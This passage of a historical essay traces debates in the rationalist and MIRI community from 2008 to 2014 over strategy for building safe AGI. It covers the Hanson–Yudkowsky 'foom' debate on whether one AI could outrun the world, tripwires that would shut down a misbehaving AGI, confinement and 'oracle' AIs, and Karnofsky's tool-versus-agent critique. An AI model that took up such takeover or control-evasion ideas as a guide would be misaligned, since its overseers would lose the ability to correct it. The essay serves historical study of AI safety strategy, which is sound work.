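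That project was not ready to compete. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky described admitting to himself that he did not know how to build a Friendly AI and should not start writing one. He added that anyone in AGI who says this loses status, because colleagues and the public want to see programmers at work. He was right to stop, since a team that builds an AI without knowing how to make it safe is one of the careless projects it fears. But stopping to work out the theory gives everyone else more time to finish first. His plan was much the same five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". It would bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems and find the money to pay them.

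The institute could lose the race and still be useful if it published a theory of Friendliness that the winner adopted. The winner would have to know the theory, believe it and accept whatever delay it caused, so this version of the plan depends on persuading developers. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reports that participants at a community training camp later favoured persuading as many AI researchers as possible to take safety seriously. A small project can also do harm if its discoveries leak to less careful developers, or if its own AI turns out not to be Friendly. Yudkowsky classified plans by how many people's help they need, which leaves out the people who would have to live with the result, the subject of Hibbard's earlier complaint.

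### The debate with Hanson

The case for a small project depended on whether one AI could leave the rest of the world far behind. From November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

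Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are each useful for improving the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked readers what would convince them that the company had even a tiny chance. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community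 of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better than Engelbart's team.

Yudkowsky asked in return how Engelbart differed from earlier cases in which something had taken over the world, such as the rise of the human brain. Hanson answered by listing factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens if competitors have very unequal resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy from one another. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

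Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list after correcting a misunderstanding. Hanson had used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that lets one competitor dominate, whereas Yudkowsky used it for an AI's values and behaviour, since an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still treat them well. Hanson reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then suggested further factors, and Hanson added many of them but said he didn't understand one, "recursivity", Yudkowsky's word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson saw no reason why AIs should gain more from past successes than human toolmakers do. Yudkowsky thought recursivity was the main reason that human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

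By the fourth post, the two had separated how powerful one AI might become from whether it would be benevolent. They had also found the assumption they disagreed on most. This was useful to anyone choosing a strategy, because a majority strategy has time to work if leaks and trade keep competitors close together. Hanson advised people who fear a single winner to encourage whatever narrows the gap. That doesn't require universal agreement or one brilliant team, but leaks that keep competitors level also give careless ones powerful designs.

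They did not reach agreement. Near the end, Yudkowsky reluctantly listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*, without defending them, so that they could at least agree on what he believed. He first claimed that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than a human. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from a large stock of electronic data. An AI that needs so little from outsiders could pull ahead on its own. The two debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and both were still defending their positions in 2013.

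Later progress has supported Hanson on several points. Language models need enormous amounts of text and computing power, and companies quickly reproduce one another's advances. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and general learning methods overtook that approach. Neither result shows what will happen once AIs do most of the work of improving AI, the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

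In their public debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other's actual claims and changed their wording in response to criticism, and readers could see what they disagreed about. But the debate didn't settle the disagreement. Someone deciding whether to fund a Friendly AI project in 2009 still had to choose between their views or act without knowing who was right.

### Two fundraising appeals

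In March 2009, Yudkowsky compared two appeals for money in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, a post on LessWrong. At the synagogue he had to attend when he was young, the rabbi and the treasurer explained the year's expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later, he wrote an appeal for a non-profit (MIRI, according to the book version of the post) and emailed it to several lists that covered most of its likely supporters. Almost at once, people began posting reasons not to give. Some questioned the non-profit's philosophy, while others suggested richer donors whom they didn't offer to contact. Meanwhile, donations were arriving, some with warm notes. One person sent $111.11 and explained that each extra digit stood for giving a little bit more. None of these donors told the lists that they had given.

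He blamed a culture in which atheists, programmers, science-fiction fans and similar people show their intelligence by objecting. He argued that people in this culture voice their objections but keep their agreement to themselves. At a conference, for example, nobody minds if three questioners in a row attack the speaker's slides, but he joked that the audience would flee if all three said only that the talk was brilliant.

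Suppose that 50 members of a mailing list donate without saying so, and 10 post their reasons for refusing. A member who is still deciding sees ten objections and no support, even though most people who have decided support the appeal. He may conclude that the objections are sound, since nobody has answered them. He may also conclude that the project will run out of money even if it deserves to succeed. This is a particular problem for a local strategy, which accomplishes little until it has enough money and people to finish its task, so a donor has good reason to ask whether anyone else is giving.

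Yudkowsky compared this with how cults hold together. Cult members keep their doubts private, so each one believes that everyone else is convinced, and when doubters leave, the remaining group becomes more uniform. Members of his own community hid their agreement instead, which left them just as badly informed about what the others thought. He mentioned a friend who wondered why the Raëlians, a religious group devoted to flying saucers, had about 40,000 members when a serious cause couldn't attract a thousand. Yudkowsky warned against adding nonsense to the message to copy them. He wrote that a hundred flying-saucer cults may fail for every one that becomes famous, and that people who discuss their planned lies on the public internet have no talent for lying.

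He recommended that supporters speak as openly as critics. He thought the synagogue handled this well, because members who had nothing to give stayed silent and members with objections raised them at another time. Readers who disliked postponing criticism, he said, could at least make sure both sides spoke. He wanted people to train in dissent but also to practice agreement by wearing a uniform and applauding a speaker. He also wanted them to stop being ashamed of strong feelings about a good cause, because he considered that shame the other main obstacle to group effort.

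### What the commenters made of it

Several readers recognised themselves, some saying they avoided posting agreement because it looked like flattery and others because it looked like spam. One pointed out that five minutes of praise leaves no time for questions. Another replied that leaving out praise was a fair rule for discussions but a bad one for raising money or reforming institutions, where people succeed by acting together. Anna Salamon, who worked for the Singularity Institute, suggested that people who agree should say why. Those who merely trust the speaker could admit it, so that a group could show its support without anyone mistaking it for new evidence. Other commenters wanted a button that would count the people who agreed. The existing votes did not measure agreement, because readers often voted for comments they thought wrong but worth reading. LessWrong added separate votes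 for agreement in 2022.

One commenter had a simpler explanation for the failed appeal. Donors could send a message with their payment, while everyone else could write only to the list. Few people write twice, so supporters wrote on the payment page and critics were left talking to one another on the list. The institute could have fixed this by publishing donors' messages, with their permission. Phil Goetz, another commenter, suggested that Americans keep their gifts quiet because Christian teaching discourages boasting about charity. Either explanation would account for what Yudkowsky saw, even among people who weren't inclined to object.

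His evidence is inconclusive because he recalled only one appeal of each kind and gave no count of donors or critics. The two appeals are also hard to compare, since members of a synagogue know one another, meet in person and pay for a building they use. A commenter who had worked for several charities offered slightly better evidence. The charities' mailings had raised more when they stated the average gift or quoted a donor who named an amount. This suggests that visible support encourages giving, but not that nonconformists are unusually bad at showing it.

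Goetz also objected to what Yudkowsky meant by cooperation. He counted 22 links in the post, 19 of them to Yudkowsky's own writing, and said that people who ask for cooperation too often want others to "get behind my ideas and my agenda". In his view, people who want to cooperate must be willing to compromise and to believe that others may have noticed something they missed. Yudkowsky answered that he linked to himself because he knew what he had written, which did not address the objection. Some of the people who refused to donate had questioned the institute's mission, and they may have refused because they thought the plan was wrong.

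Jacob Lyles used the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that false beliefs can help a group, because people who think God demands a sacrifice will make it, while people who reason about their own interests will leave it to others. Yudkowsky replied that rational people need not be selfish. He said they care about one another, meet repeatedly, can set up ways to enforce agreements, and can cooperate with people who reason as they do. Another commenter mentioned assurance contracts, in which each person promises to pay only if enough others do. With such a contract, donors wouldn't have to worry about whether anyone else would give, and nobody would have to keep quiet about the project's faults.

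Other replies warned that a community that praises agreement will become worse at criticism. One reader noticed that he had voted for far more comments than usual after reading the post, and that many others seemed to have done the same. A commenter called Benquo argued that if people may not criticise a project during a fundraiser, and there is always a fundraiser, then anyone with a bad cause and a good story can take the community's money. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's preferred arrangement, in which critics wait for another time, but not to his minimum proposal, that supporters and critics both speak.

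Rick Schwall tried following the advice that September. He said in the comments that he had given the Singularity Institute and its projects at least $11,000 over the past year and spent about 25 hours a week saving humanity, and he invited others to join in. One reader congratulated him and asked what he did. When Schwall answered that he mostly studied and went to a few conferences, another reader doubted that this would do much to save humanity and advised him to tone down his job description. Schwall replied that the exchange illustrated exactly what Yudkowsky had complained about. The following July he added a note saying he had learned that he'd written a lot of nonsense.

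## 2010–2013: public criticism, secrecy and planning in the open

In 2009 Yudkowsky had complained that the institute's supporters kept quiet while its critics spoke. A year later a critic argued that Yudkowsky's own public statements were driving supporters away. The argument soon widened to include what members should refuse to discuss and whether anyone could plan for AGI on a public blog.

### What a leader should say in public

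The critic was a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted on LessWrong as multifoliaterose. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he argued that when someone known for working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) says something that sounds absurd, listeners become less willing to think about the subject, whether or not the claim is true. Borrowing an idea from another LessWrong author, he wrote that people keep a rough running score of how they feel about a subject, and that an absurd-sounding claim lowers their opinion of both the subject and the speaker. He thought listeners react more strongly if the claim sounds like a bid for status, and that the effect spreads to people who never heard the claim but don't want to be associated with it.

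His main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Another colleague would be responsible for recognising a second Yudkowsky if one appeared, but Yudkowsky knew of nobody who could currently take over the project. Readers could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, and they had no way to check. Most of the clever people multifoliaterose had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and multifoliaterose thought this had made them less inclined to consider existential risk.

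He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk and that donations to the institute did more harm than good. Carl Shulman thought the institute had helped the subject's reputation on balance. Multifoliaterose answered that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money and pledge to give it once the institute made its staff speak more carefully. He wanted donors to jointly press the institute for a more careful common message.

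One reader replied that a statement shaped for one audience may lose a more important one. The institute asked rationalists for donations, so somebody was bound to ask Yudkowsky whether its work was worth more than everyone else's. If he avoided the question, the people most likely to help might trust him less. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, added that pretending to be less confident than one is amounts to lying. multifoliaterose later answered that a speaker can honestly give his reasons before his conclusion. Doing so would have helped with arguments about AI, but it is harder to see what reasons would have made the meteorite remark acceptable.

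The two sides also disagreed about whom the cause needed to reach. As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. Another commenter said he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who did nothing. This makes sense for a local strategy, which needs a small number of exceptional people, but only if those people can tolerate immodest claims. multifoliaterose knew mathematicians as clever as himself who could not. Other readers said Yudkowsky's writing had got them interested. Neither side had a fair sample, since multifoliaterose was describing people who had stayed away, while the readers who disagreed with him had already joined.

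A newcomer pointed out that someone who thinks the institute is mad donates nothing, the same as someone who has never heard of it. Provocative statements may therefore raise more money than cautious ones, because they attract enthusiasts who give. But a hostile official or scientist can do more damage than one who has never heard of the institute. Another reader listed people whose opinion could matter later, including funding agencies, technology companies, military decision-makers and students choosing careers. Offending people therefore mattered less if the institute meant to build Friendly AI by itself than if it might one day need their cooperation.

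Another commenter thought the problem was more than public relations. People who study the risk of epidemics must get their work past reviewers and government funders, and they sound credible partly because their ideas have survived this criticism. The institute had little contact with academic computer science, and its ideas had not been tested in this way. In the commenter's view, more modest language would have hidden this weakness but not fixed it.

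In October 2010 multifoliaterose withdrew part of his criticism. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* lists eight mistakes he had made. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer. He had written while upset, made personal criticisms, offered too little praise and announced his conclusions before his reasons. He had not shown his drafts to any of the institute's supporters. When he talked to Shulman afterwards, he learned of valuable work and found that he had misread some of the institute's policies.

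Most of these regrets were about presentation. He still had very little confidence that Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer colleagues could build a Friendly AI by themselves, but he now made clear that this doubt did not extend to Yudkowsky's advocacy. His own experience also slightly supported his original claim, because the way he addressed some of the people he hoped to influence had lost him their attention. In February 2014 he added a note to the first post saying that he still considered his concerns legitimate, but thought they had mattered less than he believed at the time and no longer applied to MIRI.

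### The charge of applauding AGI builders

In July 2010 James Hughes, a sociologist who ran a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued on an existential risk mailing list that people who feared AI were not acting on their beliefs. He wrote that half of the singularity subculture expected AI to solve all of humanity's problems, while the other half was about 75% certain that AI would annihilate humanity. Yet the pessimists, he said, invited the optimists to their conferences and gave them standing ovations. He asked why the pessimists talked about how a friendly, godlike AI might save everyone instead of waging a "desperate politico-military struggle" to stop AI research.

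The two beliefs are less contradictory than Hughes suggested. A person who expects AGI to be extremely powerful can think that a Friendly AGI would solve most problems and that most other AGIs would be fatal. One LessWrong commenter who held this position put the chance of death by AI at 75% or more, and supported research on Friendly AI because he thought nobody could hold back AI indefinitely. He also suspected Hughes of trying to divide a movement in which the two institutes competed for followers, though another commenter thought Hughes's disagreements were genuine.

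Someone who had answered Hughes on the mailing list offered a tactical defence, arguing that if the pessimists made enemies of the people building AGI, those people would stop telling the pessimists about their work. He also suggested that a weak group might keep a low profile until it had more power. But a low profile also has a drawback, because someone who sees worried people applaud AGI builders may reasonably conclude that they aren't very worried.

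It might be possible to delay AI even if nobody can stop it forever. One commenter thought a serious global ban might gain ten years. He reasoned that AI researchers worked openly, so governments would know whom to watch, and anyone who tried to replace them would start with little experience. But he was doubtful about bans because he thought governments would find the political will only when AGI was so close that a ban would be worse than useless. If he was right, a useful ban needed years of campaigning before the danger became obvious, and almost nobody in the community was campaigning for one.

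### The deleted post

In the same month, Yudkowsky deleted a post from LessWrong and banned discussion of its subject. The post, by a well-known member called Roko, argued that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky's reason was that thinking about such threats in enough detail might give an AI a motive to carry them out. Commenters also said the idea had given more than one person nightmares. Members had not agreed to this restraint, and Yudkowsky could enforce it only because he controlled the site.

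Members who objected to the ban could not properly test Yudkowsky's reason for it, because explaining why the idea was dangerous would have meant repeating it. A defender of the ban said that Yudkowsky had earned enough credibility on other topics for members to trust him on this one, where discussing his reasoning would do harm if he was right. An opponent replied that experts are most overconfident just outside their own field, and that writing brilliantly about reasoning did not make Yudkowsky good at judging risks or predicting how people would respond to censorship.

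A member called shokwave argued that a perfect reasoner who saw a credible person suppress an idea would raise his estimate of the danger enough to approve of the suppression. Another member said the reasoner should also lower his opinion of that person's judgement. A calculation with invented figures shows how both can be partly right. If one controversial idea in a thousand is dangerous, and a moderator deletes 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the chance that a deleted idea is dangerous is about 1.8%. That is 18 times the chance before the deletion, but the moderator has still almost certainly misjudged a harmless idea. Deleting it could still be reasonable if the possible harm were great enough and deletion would do very little harm itself.

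Opponents thought the ban did a great deal of harm. One noticed that most of its defenders belonged to Yudkowsky's circle and most of its critics did not. He suspected that Yudkowsky's position made him underestimate how bad the ban looked to others, and he expected scholars outside the circle to take Friendly AI less seriously. He also worried that someone designing an AI might fail to recognise the problem Roko had described if nobody was allowed to discuss it. Another member warned that a leader who argues from his own authority drives doubters away, and Yudkowsky himself had described the loss of doubters as part of how cults hold together.

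Roko left the site. A newcomer who otherwise admired LessWrong called the episode an extreme public relations disaster and wondered whether he wanted people to associate him with the site. A longer-standing reader said it had made him consider that Yudkowsky might have gone mad, and had lowered his estimate of the institute's chances. Members then checked LessWrong against published lists of cult characteristics. One concluded that it was probably a cult, and another answered that few of the criteria applied strongly. Members could argue about this at length on the site itself, which counts against the claim that it was a cult.

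Others thought the damage was slight, since discussion sites remove posts all the time and hardly anyone at that summer's Summit would have heard of this one. They underestimated how far the story would spread. People had time to copy the post before it was removed, and the ban made it far more interesting. One commenter predicted that the episode would appear in every history of the site. By 2014 the online magazine Slate was explaining Roko's idea to the general public, and LessWrong lifted the ban the following year. The ban could protect people only by keeping the idea from them, but it brought the idea to many who would never otherwise have seen it.

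### Asking which way to nudge the future

While some members argued over what to keep quiet, others wanted to discuss the community's whole strategy in public. Wei Dai (2011), a computer engineer known for designing a forerunner of Bitcoin, asked in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* in what direction the community should "nudge the future" to improve the odds of a good outcome. He thought Yudkowsky instinctively asked instead what quest to undertake to save the world, and he worried that this question appealed to a part of the mind built for impressing people rather than planning.

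He assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence. People could try to build one directly or first make themselves more intelligent. He suspected that existing humans were barely clever enough to build any superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also clever enough to build a safe one. A team that tried might accidentally build an unsafe one. He therefore suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up.

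Yudkowsky had argued in his 2008 chapter that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a narrow range of cases. If AI is much harder than enhancing human intelligence, enhanced humans will arrive first anyway and the work will have done no harm. Waiting could be fatal if AI is much easier. Wei Dai replied that this overlooked a plausible case in which an unsafe AI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans, and a Friendly one is much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take people and money away from enhancement while helping to bring about an unsafe AI sooner.

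He listed several ways it might do so. A project to build a Friendly AI would encourage competitive people to start their own projects. Its ideas and code would leak unless its security was nearly perfect. It would also have trouble campaigning to delay AI while trying to build it, because few people would join a campaign for delay run by an AI developer. This last point connects the choice of a local strategy to the absence of a political one.

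Critics of his proposal argued that governments and companies would build an unsafe AI within decades of it becoming possible, too soon for a generation of gifted children to help. They added that gifted people would face the same temptations as everyone else, and that persuading them to work on safety instead of faster AI might be as hard as persuading existing researchers. Nesov objected to the idea of a fixed threshold of intelligence because knowledge accumulates, so people who can invent windmills may eventually build space shuttles if their civilisation lasts. Wei Dai accepted that his argument applied only over a limited period, which he put at no more than 100 years.

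In the comments he mentioned that another member, Justin Shovelain, had privately circulated a draft that also argued for enhancing human intelligence first. Most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed. So the institute's published plan had less support among informed people than an outsider would have guessed, and a public discussion was the easiest way to learn this.

### The case for discussing strategy and the case against

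When Muehlhauser took over the institute in November 2011, he invited LessWrong readers to send him questions to answer on video. He had already spent more than 100 hours on the institute's first strategic plan. But he opposed publishing the minutes of its board meetings. Shulman had pointed out that the board could not speak frankly about possible speakers, partners and recruits if those people were going to read the minutes. Muehlhauser added that if the minutes were published, he would have to explain every decision or face waves of criticism from people who knew only the result.

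Wei Dai urged him to publish the reasons so that outsiders could find mistakes in them, donors could see that the institute thought carefully, and everyone working on existential risk could exchange ideas more easily. He cited the community's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky had long put off writing up his ideas because he thought it would take too much time, but LessWrong members made real progress when they discussed the subject, and some became the institute's research associates.

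Muehlhauser doubted that strategy would work the same way. He expected to learn more from an hour each with Bostrom and Paul Christiano, a young researcher, than from four hours of writing for strangers. He also feared sounding crazy to readers who lacked the background. He mentioned the cartoonist Scott Adams, who found that a reader might enjoy nine of his blog posts but stop reading his comic strip because of the tenth.

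His main reason was that decision theory offers results that most people in the field can agree on. A reader can work through a test case to check whether a proposed rule for making choices recommends the sensible act, but a strategist may never learn whether another plan would have turned out better. Muehlhauser thought it would take at least five years to be confident about any such comparison. Without such checks, people could discuss strategy in public for years without changing their minds. Nesov thought the contrast was too strong, because the results in decision theory had so far done little more than clarify what remained to be solved.

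Anna Salamon disagreed with Muehlhauser. She said researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes sat around a whiteboard discussing strange ideas for gaining influence or confining an AI, and felt they were making progress when one sounded more promising than usual. She thought LessWrong could do the same, though with "more surrounding political chaos". This feeling of progress is a much weaker test than a proof. Salamon also admitted that she had been making excuses when she said public discussion would take too long or lead nowhere. She had actually wanted to avoid alienating people or starting conflicts whose outcomes she couldn't predict.

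She had written that exploring strategies in detail would alienate some LessWrong members and some of the institute's supporters, but she guessed that this was not a good enough reason to avoid the discussion. One critic said the warning was worse than any detail could be, because readers would now imagine the most horrible plans they could. Another member replied that any definite plan for AGI would upset somebody, so she was about equally likely to give the warning whether the institute's ideas were terrible or harmless, and readers could learn almost nothing about the ideas from it. His logic was sound, but the critic was right that many people don't reason that way when an organisation tells them it has ideas they would dislike.

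### Open research and separate routes

Early in 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of LessWrong posts on AI strategy. He wanted to draw on a wide range of expertise, because humanity could not try several intelligence explosions and see which one worked best. His many questions included how to avoid an arms race, how to deal with governments and companies, whether bad publicity could help the cause, and which open problems were safe to discuss. A reader pointed out that this last question might itself be unsafe, since a list of forbidden topics would draw everybody's attention to them.

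Muehlhauser wondered whether a Friendly AI project might resemble the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which pays eminent scholars to think about whatever they like. Wei Dai asked how such a place would keep secrets. Muehlhauser suggested that its scholars could publish work on relatively safe problems, such as how an AI might work out what humanity wants. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate the safe problems from the dangerous ones. He argued that defining what humanity wants requires knowing what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to how a machine should reason about mathematics it has not yet worked out. Builders of an unsafe AI could use the answers too, and published results would attract newcomers who might be less careful. He wrote that he had come to think decision theory might be dangerous but was having trouble getting even himself to stop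 working on it.

Nesov wanted open research at first and secrecy later. He thought a secret project would probably never start unless people first worked openly to develop the basic theory and enough mathematicians became convinced that the problem was real. There was almost no theory yet, so he thought it was too early to stop publishing. Wei Dai answered that a research community is hard to close down once it exists, so the institute would have to stop encouraging open work well before it began its secret project.

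Nesov roughly estimated a 95% chance that humanity would never solve Friendly AI if people worked on it now, and a 97% chance if they waited until they could run human minds on computers. Working on it now would therefore raise the chance of success from 3% to 5%. These were guesses, and the gap is so small that a slightly more pessimistic guess about leaks would reverse the conclusion. Wei Dai did not accept that the figures supported open work, because he thought such work made unsafe AI more likely to arrive before any of the alternatives. Muehlhauser agreed that the dangers Wei Dai described were real but thought the benefits might still outweigh them.

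Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, showed how people could work together without settling such disputes. He was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues in Oxford and about as worried as the Singularity Institute. But he doubted that anyone would finish a Friendly AI (FAI) in time, so he was looking for alternatives. One was an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and might help people solve the remaining problems. He said he had not tried to resolve his disagreement with the Singularity Institute because, even if the institute was right, "it's valuable for the group to have someone looking into non-FAI avenues".

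This divides the labour without requiring anyone to change their mind. If one approach has a 10% chance of working and another has an independent 5% chance, a group that tries both has a 14.5% chance that at least one works. A group that argued until everyone chose the better approach would do as well only if the extra people raised that approach's chance from 10% to at least 14.5%.

The calculation assumes that neither approach harms the other, and Armstrong's colleagues were not sure of that. Wei Dai thought an oracle would be a short step from an unsafe AI, because once people knew how to build an oracle, somebody would let one act on its own. Armstrong said he did not want anyone to build AGI, but wanted to steer those who were going to build it towards an oracle. Nesov worried that developers with guidelines for oracles would consider the safety problem solved, which would make it harder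 to argue against building AGI at all. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, getting AGI researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was more than 90% of the battle.

Later in 2012 Wei Dai asked why the institute and LessWrong had produced no good strategists. He had heard from someone close to the institute that its staff had written a great deal about strategy, that several people had tried and failed to organise it, and that many felt the work was going in circles. LessWrong seemed no better to him, since people argued in various directions with little sense of progress. Muehlhauser disputed the amount of unpublished writing but accepted that strategy was "bogged down". Salamon was busy starting another organisation, Shulman was on leave, and Muehlhauser had stopped his own series because it required writing up too much basic material first.

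Wei Dai thought more writing would not be enough. A strategist had to weigh many different considerations, such as how far a small secret team could trust its own design and how quickly unsafe projects would advance, and nobody had a way to combine them except intuition. Muehlhauser did not claim to have a better method. He hoped that a planned wiki would help, along with the book Bostrom was writing, which appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. He was also reluctant to advertise for strategists because their ability was hard to judge. Mathematicians could prove their worth quickly, he said, but aspiring strategists had to read 500 pages and talk to experts for months before anyone could tell whether they were any good. When the institute asked for strategists, it got people who had thought about the subject for a month. He also said that, as things stood, he expected humanity to fail.

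### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough public criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People had repeatedly asked him to evaluate the institute. In June 2010 GiveWell published his view that it was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, though he meant to learn more and planned to attend that year's Summit. He later discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, its donor from Skype, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) also published. Tallinn hoped for practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AGI developer at Google whom Yudkowsky's manner had not put off. Looks had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

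Karnofsky (2012) posted his full critique on LessWrong that May. Unlike multifoliaterose, he showed Muehlhauser a draft first. Muehlhauser said the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour but still declined to recommend it, and gave three objections to its ideas.

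Karnofsky argued that the institute's goal was itself extremely dangerous. If it built a superintelligent AGI with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had found no mistake in the argument. The designers might have expressed their values wrongly, chosen the wrong values, or given the AI a faulty model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and the institute's plan allowed no test before everything depended on it. The institute could not easily dismiss this argument against a careful project, because it used much the same reasoning to argue that a careless one would be fatal.

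Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would instead carry out the highest-scoring action itself. A programmer can usually build a tool without making it an agent, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default. People could inspect its reasoning, and it would have no motive to deceive them. They could also use it to solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the institute's earlier work unnecessary. A programmer who insisted on launching an agent would be ignoring ordinary caution, and Karnofsky doubted that such a person would bother with a theory of Friendliness either.

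Finally, he thought the institute's work would matter only if a long series of specific things happened. Specialised programs might transform the world before AGI arrived and make earlier theories useless. Or competent programs might also be safe, since programmers already judge a program's intelligence largely by whether it does what they find helpful. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

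Karnofsky did not accept that a tiny chance of success was enough to justify a donation. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15 future lives is worth as much as saving a million people for certain, and a charity can outrank every other by promising more. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument, and that for some time he had thought it was his main disagreement with them. The institute's representatives did not use it, and told him that people should support the institute only if its arguments were strong and it worked effectively.

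The rest of the critique dealt with whether it did. Karnofsky had a poor impression of the institute's general competence and complained that it had few impressive endorsements and that outsiders had done little to test its ideas. The critique was so long that a reader proposed discussing each objection in a separate post, and reposted this part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

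Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools that summer. He pointed out that programmers know in advance what makes a good route and a driver can recognise a bad one. Neither is true of a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer, which might have effects that no human would notice before carrying it out. Deciding which effects to mention would require knowing what people care about, which is much of the problem of Friendliness. The reply shows that a tool could be dangerous without wanting anything, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, since the person who reads the plan at least has a chance to reject it.

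Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could begin as a tool. The first version of ChatGPT only produced text for a person to read. But he expected caution to keep it that way. The limit was technically easy to impose and just as easy to remove, and companies soon let their systems browse the web, write programs and run them with little supervision, because customers wanted systems that did the work instead of only describing it.

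Muehlhauser replied for the institute in a comment on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, saying that the institute was "undergoing comprehensive changes". Some of these had begun before Karnofsky wrote, so his critique did not prompt all of them. The institute moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and in December 2012 it passed the Summit to Singularity University. In 2013 it took its new name and turned to mathematics. Mathematicians outside the institute could check a proof, which partly answered the complaint that nobody could test its work.

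Karnofsky's view of AI risk changed more than his view of MIRI. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell. That year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but stated strong reservations about its research.

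## 2009–2014: the proposals for influencing AGI developers

The mathematics that MIRI took up in 2013 could protect people only if whoever built the first AGI used it. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post co-written by the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala, pointed out that the institute led in work on Friendliness because almost nobody else worked on it, but had no reason to expect a lead in building AGI. The few designs that outsiders could examine, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were "big, messy systems" with various human-like drives, so a theory about machines that pursue one clearly defined goal might not fit them. The institute's plan therefore probably depended on other people. Between 2009 and 2014, members of the community proposed reasoning with developers, advising them, befriending them, depriving them of programmers and competing with them.

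### Conversations with AGI researchers

Reasoning with developers looked promising because many of them had never heard the argument. In the exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said that the developers of specialised AI he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it had often learned about it through the institute's work. He knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups in the world, depending on how one counted. Persuasion could work only if developers had not already heard and rejected the argument, and if they changed their work once they understood it.

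Dario Amodei, a young scientist who joined the phone call, was unconvinced by the argument. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to whatever happened. Tallinn compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so unfamiliar that the steps meant to defuse it would be the most likely to set it off. He still had doubts two years later. At a meeting with MIRI in October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, though he added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Amodei later became an AI developer himself, leading research at OpenAI and co-founding Anthropic.

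Muehlhauser held his own conversations in writing and published them on LessWrong. He began with Goertzel in January 2012, and they drew up a list of statements they both accepted: AGI was likely this century, it might destroy humanity, and making it turn out well would require care. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), a later conversation in the series, notes that Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, had also accepted the list. Wang had added that his agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. Goertzel and Wang therefore accepted much of what the community wanted developers to hear while still building AGI.

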